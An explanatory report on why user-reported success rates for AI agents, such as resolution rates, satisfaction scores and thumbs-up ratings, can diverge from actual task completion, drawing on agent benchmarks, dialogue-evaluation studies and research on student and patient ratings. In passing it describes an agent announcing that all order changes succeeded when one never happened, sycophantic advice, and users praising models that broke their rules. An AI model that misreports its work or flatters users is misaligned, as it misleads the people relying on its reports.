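# How far to trust AI agent success rates based on user self-report

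## What a user-reported success rate is

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks for people, such as changing a booking or fixing a piece of code. Many companies that run such agents publish a percentage for how often the agent succeeds. That percentage is a user-reported success rate when it is based on what users say or do afterwards, such as giving a rating or a thumbs-up, saying "yes, that helped", or leaving without a complaint. In this report, task success means that the agent completed the user's task correctly, whatever anyone says about it. The user-reported rate may be close to the rate of task success or far from it, and nobody can tell which from the percentage alone.

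### From a refund to a percentage

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for customer-service agents, includes a task in which a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04 and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis wants to know how much each option would save and then choose the one that saves more, which is the return.

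The agent does this by calling a function with the order number, the item number and the credit card to refund. Davis sees only the agent's messages, not that call. Yao and colleagues therefore score the task by comparing the final order database with the one correct outcome and checking that the agent's messages include both amounts. They concede that this scoring is incomplete, because an agent could break the shop's policy by issuing the return without asking for confirmation and still pass.

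In the benchmark, a language model plays Davis. Suppose instead that Davis is a real customer of a shop that uses Fin, an AI agent sold by the company formerly called Intercom (BTW Media, *Intercom's AI support test is the resolution customers accept*). Under the definitions in Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*, the conversation is a confirmed resolution if Davis replies "Ok thanks" and an assumed resolution if Davis just closes the chat. Both count as resolved, and neither definition requires checking the order record. If the agent had returned the wrong item and announced success, "Ok thanks" would still make the conversation a confirmed resolution.

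The shop's resolution rate is the share of such conversations. Fin advertises an average rate of 76% across more than 12,000 customers, including this shop.

### The instruments and their denominators

**Satisfaction score (CSAT).** Zendesk, another maker of customer-service software, words the question "How would you rate the support you received?" Fin offers five answers, from Amazing to Terrible. The usual formula is

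CSAT = favourable ratings ÷ all ratings received

Companies calculate the score differently. Fin counts the top two answers as favourable and the middle one as negative. Zendesk uses the percentage of ratings from the past 60 days that were positive. Microsoft's agent-building product, Copilot Studio, averages the ratings to give a score out of 5, according to *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*, the manual for its analytics page. If five customers answered 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, the score would be 80% with Fin's formula and 4.2 with Microsoft's.

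The success rate is calculated only from users who received the survey and answered it. A business can set Fin to send the survey only after a positive reply, only after the customer goes quiet, or in both cases. In Microsoft's *Measuring chatbot outcomes*, the survey appears after the chatbot has confirmed success. A score collected that way comes mostly from people who have already said they are satisfied.

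**Resolution question.** In a forum thread that Bujouves (2026) opened under the title *Can I Turn off Fin asking me (as an intercom user)*, a member of Fin's support team described the default prompt as something like "Did that answer your question?" The formula is

resolution rate = (confirmed + assumed resolutions) ÷ conversations the agent was involved in

where vendors set their own rules for when silence counts as an assumed resolution. "Involved" matters as much as "resolved". Fin leaves out conversations in which the agent had no chance to answer, for instance because the business sends that topic straight to staff. An older version of the metric, still on offer as "legacy", keeps them in and so can only give the same percentage or a lower one. Fin also reports an automation rate, which is the involvement rate times the resolution rate. If a shop has 1,000 conversations, and Fin is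 involved in 700 and resolves 532, the resolution rate is 76% and the automation rate is 53%.

A sample chart in Microsoft's manual happens to show how much the choice of denominator can change a percentage. On one day, 90 abandoned sessions make up 35.6% of all outcomes. On the day before, 95 abandoned sessions make up 60.5% of the outcomes shown, because the viewer has hidden two other kinds of outcome.

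**Recommendation question.** Bain's *The Ultimate Question 2* gives the typical phrasing as "how likely is it that you would recommend us", on a scale from zero to ten, and dates the idea to a *Harvard Business Review* article of 2003. The result is the net promoter score:

NPS = % answering 9 or 10 − % answering 0 to 6

Everyone who responds counts in the denominator, but answers of 7 or 8 count toward neither of the two percentages being subtracted. If 50% of answers are 9 or 10, 30% are 7 or 8, and 20% are lower, the score is 50 − 20, or +30. The score runs from −100 to +100 and is not a share of anything, so it should not be read as a success rate, though dashboards often show it beside one. Researchers dispute whether it predicts what customers later do. It also concerns the company, and Davis's refund is only one of the things that might affect the answer.

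**Thumbs button.** Here the user rates a single message:

thumbs-up rate = thumbs up ÷ (thumbs up + thumbs down)

Microsoft's training page *Obtain user feedback* warns readers not to confuse these reactions with the survey at the end of a session. Davis might press thumbs-up on the message that promises a refund, before anyone knows whether the money will arrive. The rate can also be based on very few ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of Google's coding assistant, found ratings on about 200 turns (0.6% of all turns), in 2% of conversations.

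### Four things the number may be taken to mean

Someone who reads "76% resolved" could take it in any of these ways:

- The agent did the task.
- The user believes the agent did the task.
- The user liked the interaction.
- The user did not complain.

Asking users whether their issue was resolved measures whether they believe it was. Satisfaction surveys and thumbs buttons measure whether they liked the experience, and an assumed resolution shows only that nobody complained. None of these measures whether the agent completed the task. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, judge completion by whether a desired state was reached or set criteria were met. They add that an agent may complete a task and still give the user a poor experience.

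*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), an Amazon study of how teams choose between customer-service agents, includes a transcript in which the customer was satisfied but the task was incomplete. A simulated customer asked for all pending T-shirt orders to be purple, small, v-neck and polyester. The agent checked the customer's identity, listed the options and reported that both changes had gone through. The customer ended the chat satisfied, and human raters who read the conversation gave it 5.5 out of 7. But the agent had made only 12 of the 13 necessary tool calls correctly, and one pending order never changed.

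User satisfaction and measured task completion can disagree in either direction. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models on 74 web tasks for simulated users, whom a language model played from written profiles. They separately recorded task completion, satisfaction and whether the user believed the task was done. Of the 646 runs for these users that met every requirement, 25.9% got a satisfaction rating of 3 or lower out of 5. In another run, an older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer, and the agent stopped before sending it. The automatic check marked this as a failure because it was written for the original instruction to send the offer. The user gave the run 5 out of 5, which seems reasonable since they had wanted to confirm the price first.

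People in quality management have long known that customers who don't complain aren't necessarily satisfied. The ISO 9000:2015 standard notes, under its definition of customer satisfaction, that few complaints do not necessarily imply high satisfaction, and neither does meeting the requirements that the customer agreed to. ERA, the European Union's railway agency, reprints the definition and these notes.

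A company could separate these meanings by asking about each one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench tasks and then answer one question about task success and six about the quality of the interaction. The success question had five possible answers, including one for cases where policy ruled out the request and the agent correctly explained this. A yes-or-no question doesn't offer that option, and Davis, who got a refund for the bottle but was refused the exchanges, could fairly answer either way.

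### Construct validity and ranking validity

A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after. It has ranking validity if it puts agents in the right order, even when its absolute values are wrong. Three invented agents show the difference:

| Agent | Satisfaction score | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 71% |
| B | 91% | 66% |
| C | 79% | 40% |

The satisfaction score is a poor measure of task success for all three agents, overstating it by 17 points for A, 25 for B and 39 for C. It correctly ranks C last but wrongly ranks B above A, which would lead a buyer to choose B over A. The standard measure of how well two rankings agree is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1), where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. It equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and here it is 0.5. If B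 had scored 85% for satisfaction, ρ would be 1, but the score would still overstate B's success by 19 points.

Real data can look worse than the table. Bodhwani and colleagues had a language model play an ordinary shopper and rate conversations only on how they felt. It gave one version of Qwen3-32B an average of 5.60 out of 7 and GPT-5.4 an average of 5.56, although the Qwen agent had completed 37% of its tasks and GPT-5.4 had completed 77%.

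An LLM judge ranked the agents far better. This language model scored full transcripts, including tool calls, and was instructed to prioritize policy and task resolution. Its ranking of 25 agents correlated with their ranking by verified success at ρ = 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were within 10 percentage points of each other, the judge ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time, compared with 0.9% for pairs further apart. Because customers can't see the agents' work as the judge could, there is no reason to expect a correlation of 0.94 from their reports.

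### Level, comparison and alarm

How much validity a rate needs depends on what someone does with it. A little algebra helps. Let p be the agent's true task success, a the share of successful tasks that the company counts as successes, and b the share of failed tasks that it counts as successes anyway. The published rate is then

r = a·p + b·(1 − p)

A buyer who reads a published 76% as an absolute level, with about three in four problems solved, needs to know a and b, the shares of solved and unsolved problems that users report as solved. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.4, the true success rate is 72%. If b is 0.6 instead, it is 53%. The difference can affect what customers pay. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) describes a pricing model that charged customers for each problem the agent resolved and now also charges for some planned handovers to staff.

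Published success rates can show which of two agents is better even if nobody knows a and b, provided both values are the same for the two agents and a is larger than b. The published rates then differ by (a − b) times the true difference. Fin makes this kind of comparison when it advertises 8.6% more confirmed resolutions for one of its models than for the model's predecessor. The comparison can mislead when b differs between agents. For example, if a new version announces success more confidently and b rises from 0.4 to 0.5 as a result, the 76% published rate becomes 79% even though the agent completes no more tasks.

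Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Intercom reported an average resolution rate of 67% for Fin in March 2026, when 7,000 teams used the agent, and 76% later, when more than 12,000 did. The rise could come from better work by the agent, a different mix of businesses, or both.

An operator may use the rate **as an alarm**, only to learn that something broke. For this, a and b can take any values, provided they hold steady and differ enough for a real fall in p to show. Microsoft's training page suggests a similar use, watching the trend in thumbs-up ratings after changing the agent. This is the least demanding use, but it isn't safe. Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately broke an agent in four ways and had people rate the conversations. Three of the broken versions averaged between 2.69 and 3.12 out of 7, low enough to notice. The fourth, which a limit on conversation length cut off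 mid-task, completed nothing but averaged 4.64, above the standard version's 4.15. The raters read only 150 transcripts across all twelve versions, so these averages are rough, but an operator relying on them would have missed the fourth failure.

### Three views

Some people argue that users should judge success because they know best what counts as finishing the task, including conditions that nobody wrote down. A check written in advance will sometimes mark good work as a failure, as it did when the agent was right not to send the job offer.

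Others hold that user approval is different from success, because users see the conversation but not the work behind it. Bodhwani and colleagues told their raters in the instructions, "An agent can feel great yet not actually solve your problem".

Under a middle position, the operator first compares user ratings on a sample of tasks with outcome checks that do not depend on the user's opinion. The operator then relies on the ratings only for the agents and uses where the two agreed.

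## The case for letting users judge

Often only the user knows everything they want from a task. People who favour user judgement think the job-offer run, in which the automatic check missed one of the user's conditions, is typical. Someone who asks an agent for a quiet hotel near a conference also has a budget, a limit on how far they will walk and bad memories of last year's hotel, but may type in only one of these.

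Outcome checks also need something to inspect, such as the database record of a refund. When the task is to write a letter of complaint or explain a tax form, the agent produces only text, and the usual alternative to asking the user is to ask someone else to judge the same text.

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, measured what an evaluator loses by using outside judges instead of the people who typed the queries. They had paid assessors contribute 23,530 queries from their own Google histories. They then showed a sample of these queries, each with two lists of ten results, to the person who had typed the query (its owner) and to five others. In five experiments, they built the lists so that one was better on average. One of these compared Google's top ten results for a query with the top ten for the same query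 without its third word. Owners favoured the better list more strongly than outsiders did in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In the missing-word experiment, 24 owners would have been enough to show which list was better, compared with 43 outsiders.

The advantage was real but small, at most 0.049 on a scale from −1 to +1, and in one experiment owners and outsiders needed the same sample size. Chouldechova and Mease also cite an earlier study by Voorhees, who found that comparisons of search systems changed little when the judges had not written the topics themselves. Outsiders may therefore be good enough to rank systems, even if they misjudge individual answers.

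Outside judges probably do worse as requests become more personal. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test language models, human judges agreed on the better of two answers 94% of the time when the prompts weren't tailored to a particular user. Answers to tailored prompts were harder to judge, because the judges had to keep track of more constraints and imagine the preferences of someone they might not agree with.

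Another argument for letting users judge is that a company runs a support agent for its customers. If they leave content, it is unclear whose interests an evaluator would serve by overruling them. Fred Reichheld's case for the recommendation question starts from a similar idea. This is a good reason to measure satisfaction, but it doesn't make satisfaction a measure of task success. Mei Davis, the customer with the water bottle, decides whether a return or an exchange is the right outcome. But Davis could be wrong about a factual question, such as whether the money went to the right card. A defender of user judgement can reply that Davis will find out when the card statement arrives, so the company should ask Davis later instead of asking someone else.

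### PARADISE

Dialogue researchers gave this view a mathematical form in the 1990s, when the agents were telephone systems that looked up trains or read out email. Two of them, Danieli and Gerbino, had compared a pair of train-timetable agents. One of the agents asked callers to confirm each item explicitly. It succeeded more often, but its calls were about twice as long, and the comparison gave no way to decide which mattered more. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed to let the callers decide. They took user satisfaction as the criterion and estimated how much task success and various kinds of trouble contributed to it:

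Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

- κ (kappa) is task success. The evaluator compares the details that the caller and the agent exchanged, such as the departure city and the train time, with an answer key. Then κ = (P(A) − P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of details that match and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. If 79.5% match and chance would give 7.9%, κ is 0.78.
- Each cᵢ is a cost of the dialogue, such as its length or the number of utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings.
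- N puts these quantities on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.
- α and the wᵢ are weights, which show how much each factor matters to users.

The evaluator asks users to rate their satisfaction after each dialogue, then uses linear regression to find the weights that best predict those ratings. With these weights, the evaluator can predict satisfaction from the success and cost measures without further surveys, though Walker and colleagues warn against applying the weights to other agents or tasks.

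They illustrate the method with invented data for 16 callers. The regression gives κ a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. Agent A is more accurate, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66 for agent B. But A's callers average 27 repair utterances and B's only about 10, so B's overall score is 0.44 and A's is −0.44. With so few callers, the difference falls just short of statistical significance. If callers mind repairs that much, the less accurate agent is better by their standard.

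Someone who accepts the argument from purpose should accept that result. But PARADISE measures task success separately from the ratings, by scoring it against an answer key, and uses the ratings only to determine how much success counts in the formula. A company that publishes its average rating as a success rate has skipped the scoring against an answer key.

Walker and colleagues also concede that their success measure records only whether the details match. It therefore gives no extra credit to an agent that suggests an express train over a local one, although a passenger would notice the difference.

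With real callers, task success turned out to be one influence on satisfaction among several. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2011) covers 219 calls by 73 people to ELVIS, an agent that read out email over the phone. The fitted formula was

Performance = 0.27·Comp + 0.54·MRS − 0.09·BargeIn% + 0.15·Rejection%

where Comp is the caller's yes or no on whether they had completed the task and MRS is a score for speech recognition. The other two terms are how often callers interrupted and how often ELVIS rejected what it heard as unclear. Speech recognition had twice the weight of completion, and the whole formula explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction.

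Even the completion term was self-reported. Callers had written down the information they got from ELVIS, so the study could have scored completion objectively. It used their own reports of success because earlier results had indicated that perceived success predicted satisfaction better than the objective measure did. This would be expected if satisfaction depends on what users believe happened.

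Other studies found different combinations of factors. *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* found that only speech recognition and the number of turns the caller took were significant, and that together they explained 42% of the variation. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, which concerned train timetables, found that speech recognition mattered most, followed by task success and then elapsed time, and that together they explained 55%.

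In *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), Hajdinjak and Mihelič studied what mattered to users of a weather-information service when a hidden person replaced speech recognition. Task success was nearly perfect in both of their experiments, with κ at 0.94 and 0.98, so it could explain little of the variation in satisfaction. In the first experiment, the strongest predictor was how often the system told callers that the information wasn't available, which lowered satisfaction even though such a reply can be correct. In the second, where software took over managing the dialogue, none of the same predictors appeared in the formula for satisfaction. Hajdinjak and Mihelič also cite Hone and Graham's objection that adding up survey answers about voice quality, pace and ease makes sense only if they all measure the same thing.

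### What complaints are worth

The best recent evidence for trusting users comes from what they write during a conversation. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examines whether users' complaints help a language model fix mistakes it would otherwise miss.

In their first test, they took 500 hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, with answers from a strong model, and had another model write four corrupted versions of each answer. One version swapped cause and effect, one replaced a key name or number, one reversed a piece of logic, and one left out a crucial detail. For example, a database command for deleting inactive users would delete every user if its condition were left out. The corrupting model also wrote a short, casual complaint about each of the 2,000 bad answers, in the style of a user typing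 on a phone.

The second test used 1,000 cases from real conversations, in which a model had picked out users' complaints and corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped all praise, as well as complaints that reflected one person's circumstances, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Only 47.9% of the complaints remained after this second filter.

Two "improver" models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the issue. Separately, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint and chose the better one. The last column below covers only the cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the issue and the one made without it did not.

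| Test and improver | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge preferred the fixed answer when only one was fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, small | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaints, large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The complaints helped in every case, and helped the weaker model most. The last column matters more for choosing between users and other judges. For the large improver on real conversations, the judge chose the answer that still had the problem 63% of the time.

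Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this happens because a model that can't find an error when revising an answer also tends to miss it when judging one. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of answers from the small improver in which only one answer fixed the planted error. It chose correctly 88% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error without help, and 72% of the time on questions where it had needed the complaint. Revisions made without a complaint also included more style changes, which the judge seems to have favored.

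This seems to conflict with the Amazon study, in which an LLM judge's ranking of customer-service agents nearly matched their ranking by verified success. But that judge could read the tool calls, while here the judge had to spot a reversed condition or a missing step in a long answer on its own. A user who has just run the code and watched it fail has information that the judge lacks.

The results on real conversations are weaker than the table suggests. The automatic check agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but much less on real conversations (0.24). For the real complaints, "fixed" means that the revision did what the user asked, whether or not the user was right, which favors a model that reads the complaint. The planted errors are more convincing evidence because the researchers knew what the mistakes were.

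### Why feedback can still be noisy

A year earlier, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had reached a less encouraging conclusion in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. In two large collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat, they found that more than half of the later user messages in longer conversations contained feedback, most of it negative. They then had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to prompts that had drawn complaints. For one, it was given the original answer and the complaint along with the prompt, and for the other, only the user's request.

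A reward model, a model trained to score answers, compared the two versions. The one written with the complaint won 48% of the time on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat. When the reward model wasn't given the complaint either, those figures fell to 19% and 9%.

Training on the new answers gave mixed results. On a benchmark of short questions, Vicuna-7B, a small model, scored 6.86 after training on the complaint-based answers from WildChat and 6.38 after training on the answers written from scratch. On a benchmark of longer and harder questions, it scored 23.4 with the complaint-based answers and 28.0 with the others.

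The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues got the same kind of result when they had a judge compare whole answers. On real conversations, the judge preferred the large improver's revisions made without the complaint by 55% to 33%. They attribute this to the judge's blind spots. The drop that Liu and colleagues saw when the scorer wasn't shown the complaint fits that explanation, because a scorer that isn't told what the user wanted can't credit an answer for providing it.

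The papers also addressed different questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mainly asked whether a revision fixed a particular problem, but a revision can fix the problem and still be worse overall. Liu and colleagues asked whether the complaint made the whole answer better, and whether a model trained on many such answers improved on other people's questions. They also kept the personal complaints that the later study filtered out. The request for vegan pasta is right for the person who made it, but a model that learns from it to make every pasta recipe vegan becomes worse for most people.

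A biased judge might also explain the training results, since language models scored those benchmarks too, but this is less clear. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and did not train any models, and they say only that they expect their findings to carry over to training.

Liu and colleagues found that prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both collections, and in LMSYS they were also of lower quality. Many of those LMSYS users were trying to get a model to break its own rules, and they praised it when it did. Their praise accurately reported that they got what they wanted, even though the model's rules forbade it.

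### From complaints to a percentage

These experiments show that a specific complaint usually contains useful information. But a success rate requires an estimate of how many tasks failed, including those that nobody complained about.

Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks and fails at 40. Fifteen customers complain, and every complaint is correct and detailed. If the company counts the other 85 tasks as successes, it will report a success rate of 85% when the true rate is 60%. In the formula from the previous section, b is the share of failures counted as successes, which here is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. We can't use Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data to estimate b, because every case in it comes with a complaint. In the planted-error test, a model wrote a complaint for every bad answer, but real users don't complain every time, and few leave ratings.

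A rating also loses most of what made the complaints useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried weaker versions of the feedback on a sample of the planted errors. A complaint that gave the correction raised the large model's rate of fixes by 9 points and the small model's by 32. One that only described the problem raised them by about 6 and 17 points, and a bare "wrong" by 3 and 10. A thumbs-down is closest to the bare "wrong", which gave about a third of the benefit of a complaint with the correction. A company that trusts its users' judgement would do better to read what they write than to average their scores.

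## The case that approval is not success

People who think that approval differs from success can accept that complaints are informative. What worries them is the favourable ratings. Their argument has four steps:

1. A rating records how a user feels at the moment of answering.
2. That feeling depends on the agent's tone and on how much effort the user had to make, as well as on the result.
3. At that moment the user may be unable to see the result, or may not know enough to judge it.
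4. The rating then rests mostly on tone and effort, so it can be high when the task failed and low when it succeeded.

Mei Davis's refund fits these steps because an agent that refunds the wrong card can have the same conversation with Davis as one that refunds the right card.

An experiment by Legg and Wilson supports the second step. *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research* (Benton and Li, 2019) describes how an instructor taught students to take a pulse, holding some students' wrists and only explaining the method to others. The students then watched a video lecture by the same instructor. Those whose wrists the instructor had held rated the lecture and the teaching higher.

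But the argument shows only that ratings can be wrong, not that they usually are. If the agents that finish the work are also the pleasant ones, ratings could still track success well. Teaching is a good place to check, because some universities were already collecting student ratings in the 1920s and researchers have compared them with exam results many times.

### Ratings of teachers

The usual test is a multisection study, in which several instructors teach the same course to separate sections of students, who all take the same final exam. Researchers then check whether the sections that rated their instructor more highly also scored better. In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled 68 such studies and found a correlation of 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Cohen concluded that students do "a pretty good job" of telling teachers apart by how much they have learned.

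Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, repeated the exercise with 97 studies and got much lower figures:

| Studies | Average correlation | After correction for small studies |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| The 34 that allowed for students' prior knowledge or ability | 0.16 | −0.06 |

The correction matters because many of the studies covered ten sections or fewer. Two studies of five sections each reported correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. A study that small needs a very large correlation to reach statistical significance, and journals prefer significant results, so the small studies that get published tend to report inflated correlations. Prior ability matters because a section full of strong students may do well on the exam whoever teaches it.

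Uttl and colleagues conclude that ratings and learning are unrelated, which goes slightly further than their data support. In the 34 better-controlled studies, one statistical test detected small-study bias and another didn't, and different corrections gave average correlations from −0.06 to 0.08. Results also varied between studies much more than chance would explain, so ratings may track learning in some courses. *Validation of a Short Scale for Student Evaluation of Teaching Ratings* reports a correlation of 0.26 at one polytechnic. This is higher than the corrected averages, as the paper points out, but close to the uncorrected average of 0.23.

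The reported correlation also seems to depend on who did the research. In *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, Uttl, Cnudde and White (2019) checked who wrote the same 97 studies. The average correlation was 0.57 in the 15 studies with an author tied to an organisation that sells rating systems, and 0.06 in the 43 with no identified conflict of interest. Conflicts were more common in older and smaller studies, so money may not explain the whole gap. Still, companies that publish success rates for the AI agents they sell have a similar interest in the result.

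Benton and Li work for one of those organisations, the IDEA Center, and defend student ratings against what they see as weak research. Their best evidence comes from a single course in which students rated their own progress on particular learning objectives. Higher ratings on the objectives that mattered for the course went with higher scores on four of five exams, while ratings on the other objectives had almost no relationship with scores. This suggests companies would learn more by asking users about a specific result than by asking for a general rating.

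But even a direct question about the result can mislead. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups. For one class, the first group worked on problems together before seeing the solutions, while the second listened to a polished lecture on the same problems and solutions. The groups swapped methods for the next class. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question test written by a researcher who hadn't seen the teaching materials.

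Students rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower when they worked on the problems themselves, but they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test. A university that chose between the two methods by asking students how much they had learned would have picked the one that led to lower test scores.

Deslauriers and colleagues think the smoothness of the lecture misled the students. Of the 17 they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed by comparison. They also cite an experiment with two versions of a five-minute video. Students expected to remember less from a halting speaker than from a fluent one, but they remembered just as much. At Harvard, students who already knew more physics were better at judging what they had learned.

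Deslauriers and colleagues argue that novelty alone does not explain why students disliked the active classes, because the pure lectures were also a change from the courses' usual mix of lecturing and some group activities. Video recordings also showed no sign that students had picked up a bad mood from each other. The study is still limited because each student attended only two of its classes, and the researchers expect that students can discover the value of active classes over a whole semester.

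Ratings given at the end of a course can miss results that appear only later. Kornell and Hausman (2016), in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, review two studies that followed students into later courses. In the larger one, Carrell and West used ten years of records from over 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigned students to instructors at random and made the follow-up courses compulsory. They estimated each calculus instructor's contribution by comparing students' grades with those predicted from their backgrounds. Highly rated instructors contributed more to grades in their own course but less to grades in later ones. Braga and colleagues found the same pattern among about 1,200 students at Bocconi University in Italy.

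Kornell and Hausman suspect that the better teachers made their courses harder in useful ways, though they call this speculation. The Air Force instructors could also see the exams in advance, so some may have taught to the test. Benton and Li object that Carrell and West asserted, without citing anything, that teachers can raise their ratings by inflating grades or cutting content. That is a fair criticism of how Carrell and West introduced their study, but it doesn't explain the pattern in the grades.

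### Ratings of doctors

The medical evidence is more dramatic and less reliable. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. Four of the five satisfaction questions asked how often doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time. The fifth asked for an overall rating of care from 0 to 10. The study compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, income, insurance, illness and previous health care use.

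In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and spent 8.8% more on health care. They were somewhat less likely to visit an emergency department. Among the 36,428 people the researchers could track for deaths, over an average of 3.9 years, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying (95% confidence interval, 5% to 53%).

Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs that do little good and carry some risk. Alternatively, seriously ill people may depend more on their doctors and so rate them more highly. But the satisfied patients reported better health, and when the researchers excluded people with poor health and several chronic diseases, the difference in the risk of death rose to 44%.

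Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) ask in the subtitle of *Satisfied to Death* whether the result is spurious, and they offer several methodological reasons why satisfied patients might have more admissions, higher spending and more deaths. Brenda Sirovich, in a response quoted in the forum thread *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, was concerned that the excess in deaths was much larger than the excess in hospital admissions. This is a good point, because if unnecessary treatment were causing the extra deaths, one would expect a large difference in treatment too.

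*Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* later tested part of the proposed explanation. It compared groups of patients by how much low-value care they had received from their primary care practices, and found that the groups that received more did not give meaningfully better ratings. This study was also correlational, but its findings make it less plausible that doctors gain approval by ordering useless tests.

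In Fenton and colleagues' large national sample, high satisfaction did not indicate a lower risk of death. The results don't show that pleasing patients harms them. Because the study compares patients rather than doctors, it also can't show whether ratings would rank doctors incorrectly. The teaching experiments are better evidence that approval and success can diverge.

### What teaching and medicine have in common

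Students and patients are in a similar position when they fill in a survey. They usually lack the expertise to judge the work, which is why they went to a teacher or doctor. Much of the outcome also comes later, in the next course or in years of health. But they can easily tell whether someone treated them pleasantly, so a patient may know that the doctor listened without knowing whether the prescription was right.

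People can't judge a result if they lack expertise or if it only becomes clear later. Pleasant treatment gives them something else to rate, which explains why the ratings may be high rather than random. Ratings can mislead even when only some of these conditions hold. At Harvard, students took the test minutes after the survey, so there was little delay, but inexperience and a smooth lecture were enough to mislead them.

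Users who can see nothing of the result approve of failed tasks at the same rate as successful ones. In the earlier formula for a published success rate, r = a·p + b·(1 − p), this makes a equal to b, so r = a and the published rate doesn't depend on p, the true success rate. If a and b are both 0.8, the company would publish 80% whether its agent completed nine tasks in ten or one in ten.

### A refund, a code change, a booking and some advice

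For AI agents, pleasant treatment is easy to perceive in every kind of task, since the user reads the agent's messages. The other two conditions vary, which leads to different predictions about a survey sent at the end of the chat:

| Task | Can the user judge the result? | When does the result show? | Failures the rating should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Yes | Days later, on the card statement | The agent refuses or doesn't understand |
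| Code change | Programmers partly, others very little | Crashes at once, hidden faults later | The code visibly fails |
| Travel booking | Mostly | Dates and names at once, the rest on the trip | The confirmation has the wrong date or name |
| Advice | Usually not | Months later, or never | The answer is confusing or ignores the question |

For refunds, a survey sent after the card statement arrives should show whether the customer got the money, but not whether the shop's policy allowed it. A customer who gets money against the rules will probably be delighted, while one the agent correctly refuses may give a low rating. But refusals don't have to get low ratings. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which patients remained satisfied after a doctor denied a request, as long as the doctor addressed their concerns.

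How well users can judge a code change depends largely on whether they can program. A programmer who runs and reads the new code can catch many mistakes before rating the agent, while someone who can't program sees only that the button now works. Neither is likely to notice a security hole that nobody exploits until the following year, so ratings will probably reflect faults that stop the program but miss those that don't.

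An early rating should work best for a travel booking, because the user can check the confirmation immediately. Even so, the user may never learn that a cheaper flight was available. A rating collected after the trip can catch some problems that an early one misses, such as a hotel that has no record of the reservation, but it may also reflect bad weather or noise from the next room.

**Advice** is most like the lecture and the doctor's appointment. Someone who asks whether to fix their mortgage rate usually can't evaluate the answer, and even years later they won't see how the other choice would have turned out. An AI giving advice can also easily please users by agreeing with them, which is why researchers run experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Some advice is easier to judge. A person told to restart their router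 will know within minutes whether it helped, so their rating should be about as reliable as a programmer's.

Ratings should therefore be most reliable when users can check the result themselves and are surveyed after they have had a chance to do so. A company could test the effect of timing by surveying a random half of its refund customers at the end of the chat and the other half two weeks later. If approval is much lower in the second group, many of the early ratings probably came from people who didn't yet know that something had gone wrong.

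The gap between approval and success may not be as large for agents as it is in teaching. Students rate a whole semester, while a customer rates one request with a fairly clear goal. Learning also takes effort, whereas getting a refund shouldn't take much. The nearest equivalent to the Harvard classes is an agent that succeeds more often because it asks more of its users, like the train-timetable agent that made callers confirm every item. Only experiments that compare users' reports with agents' results can show how often approval and success differ.

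### Satisfaction is worth having

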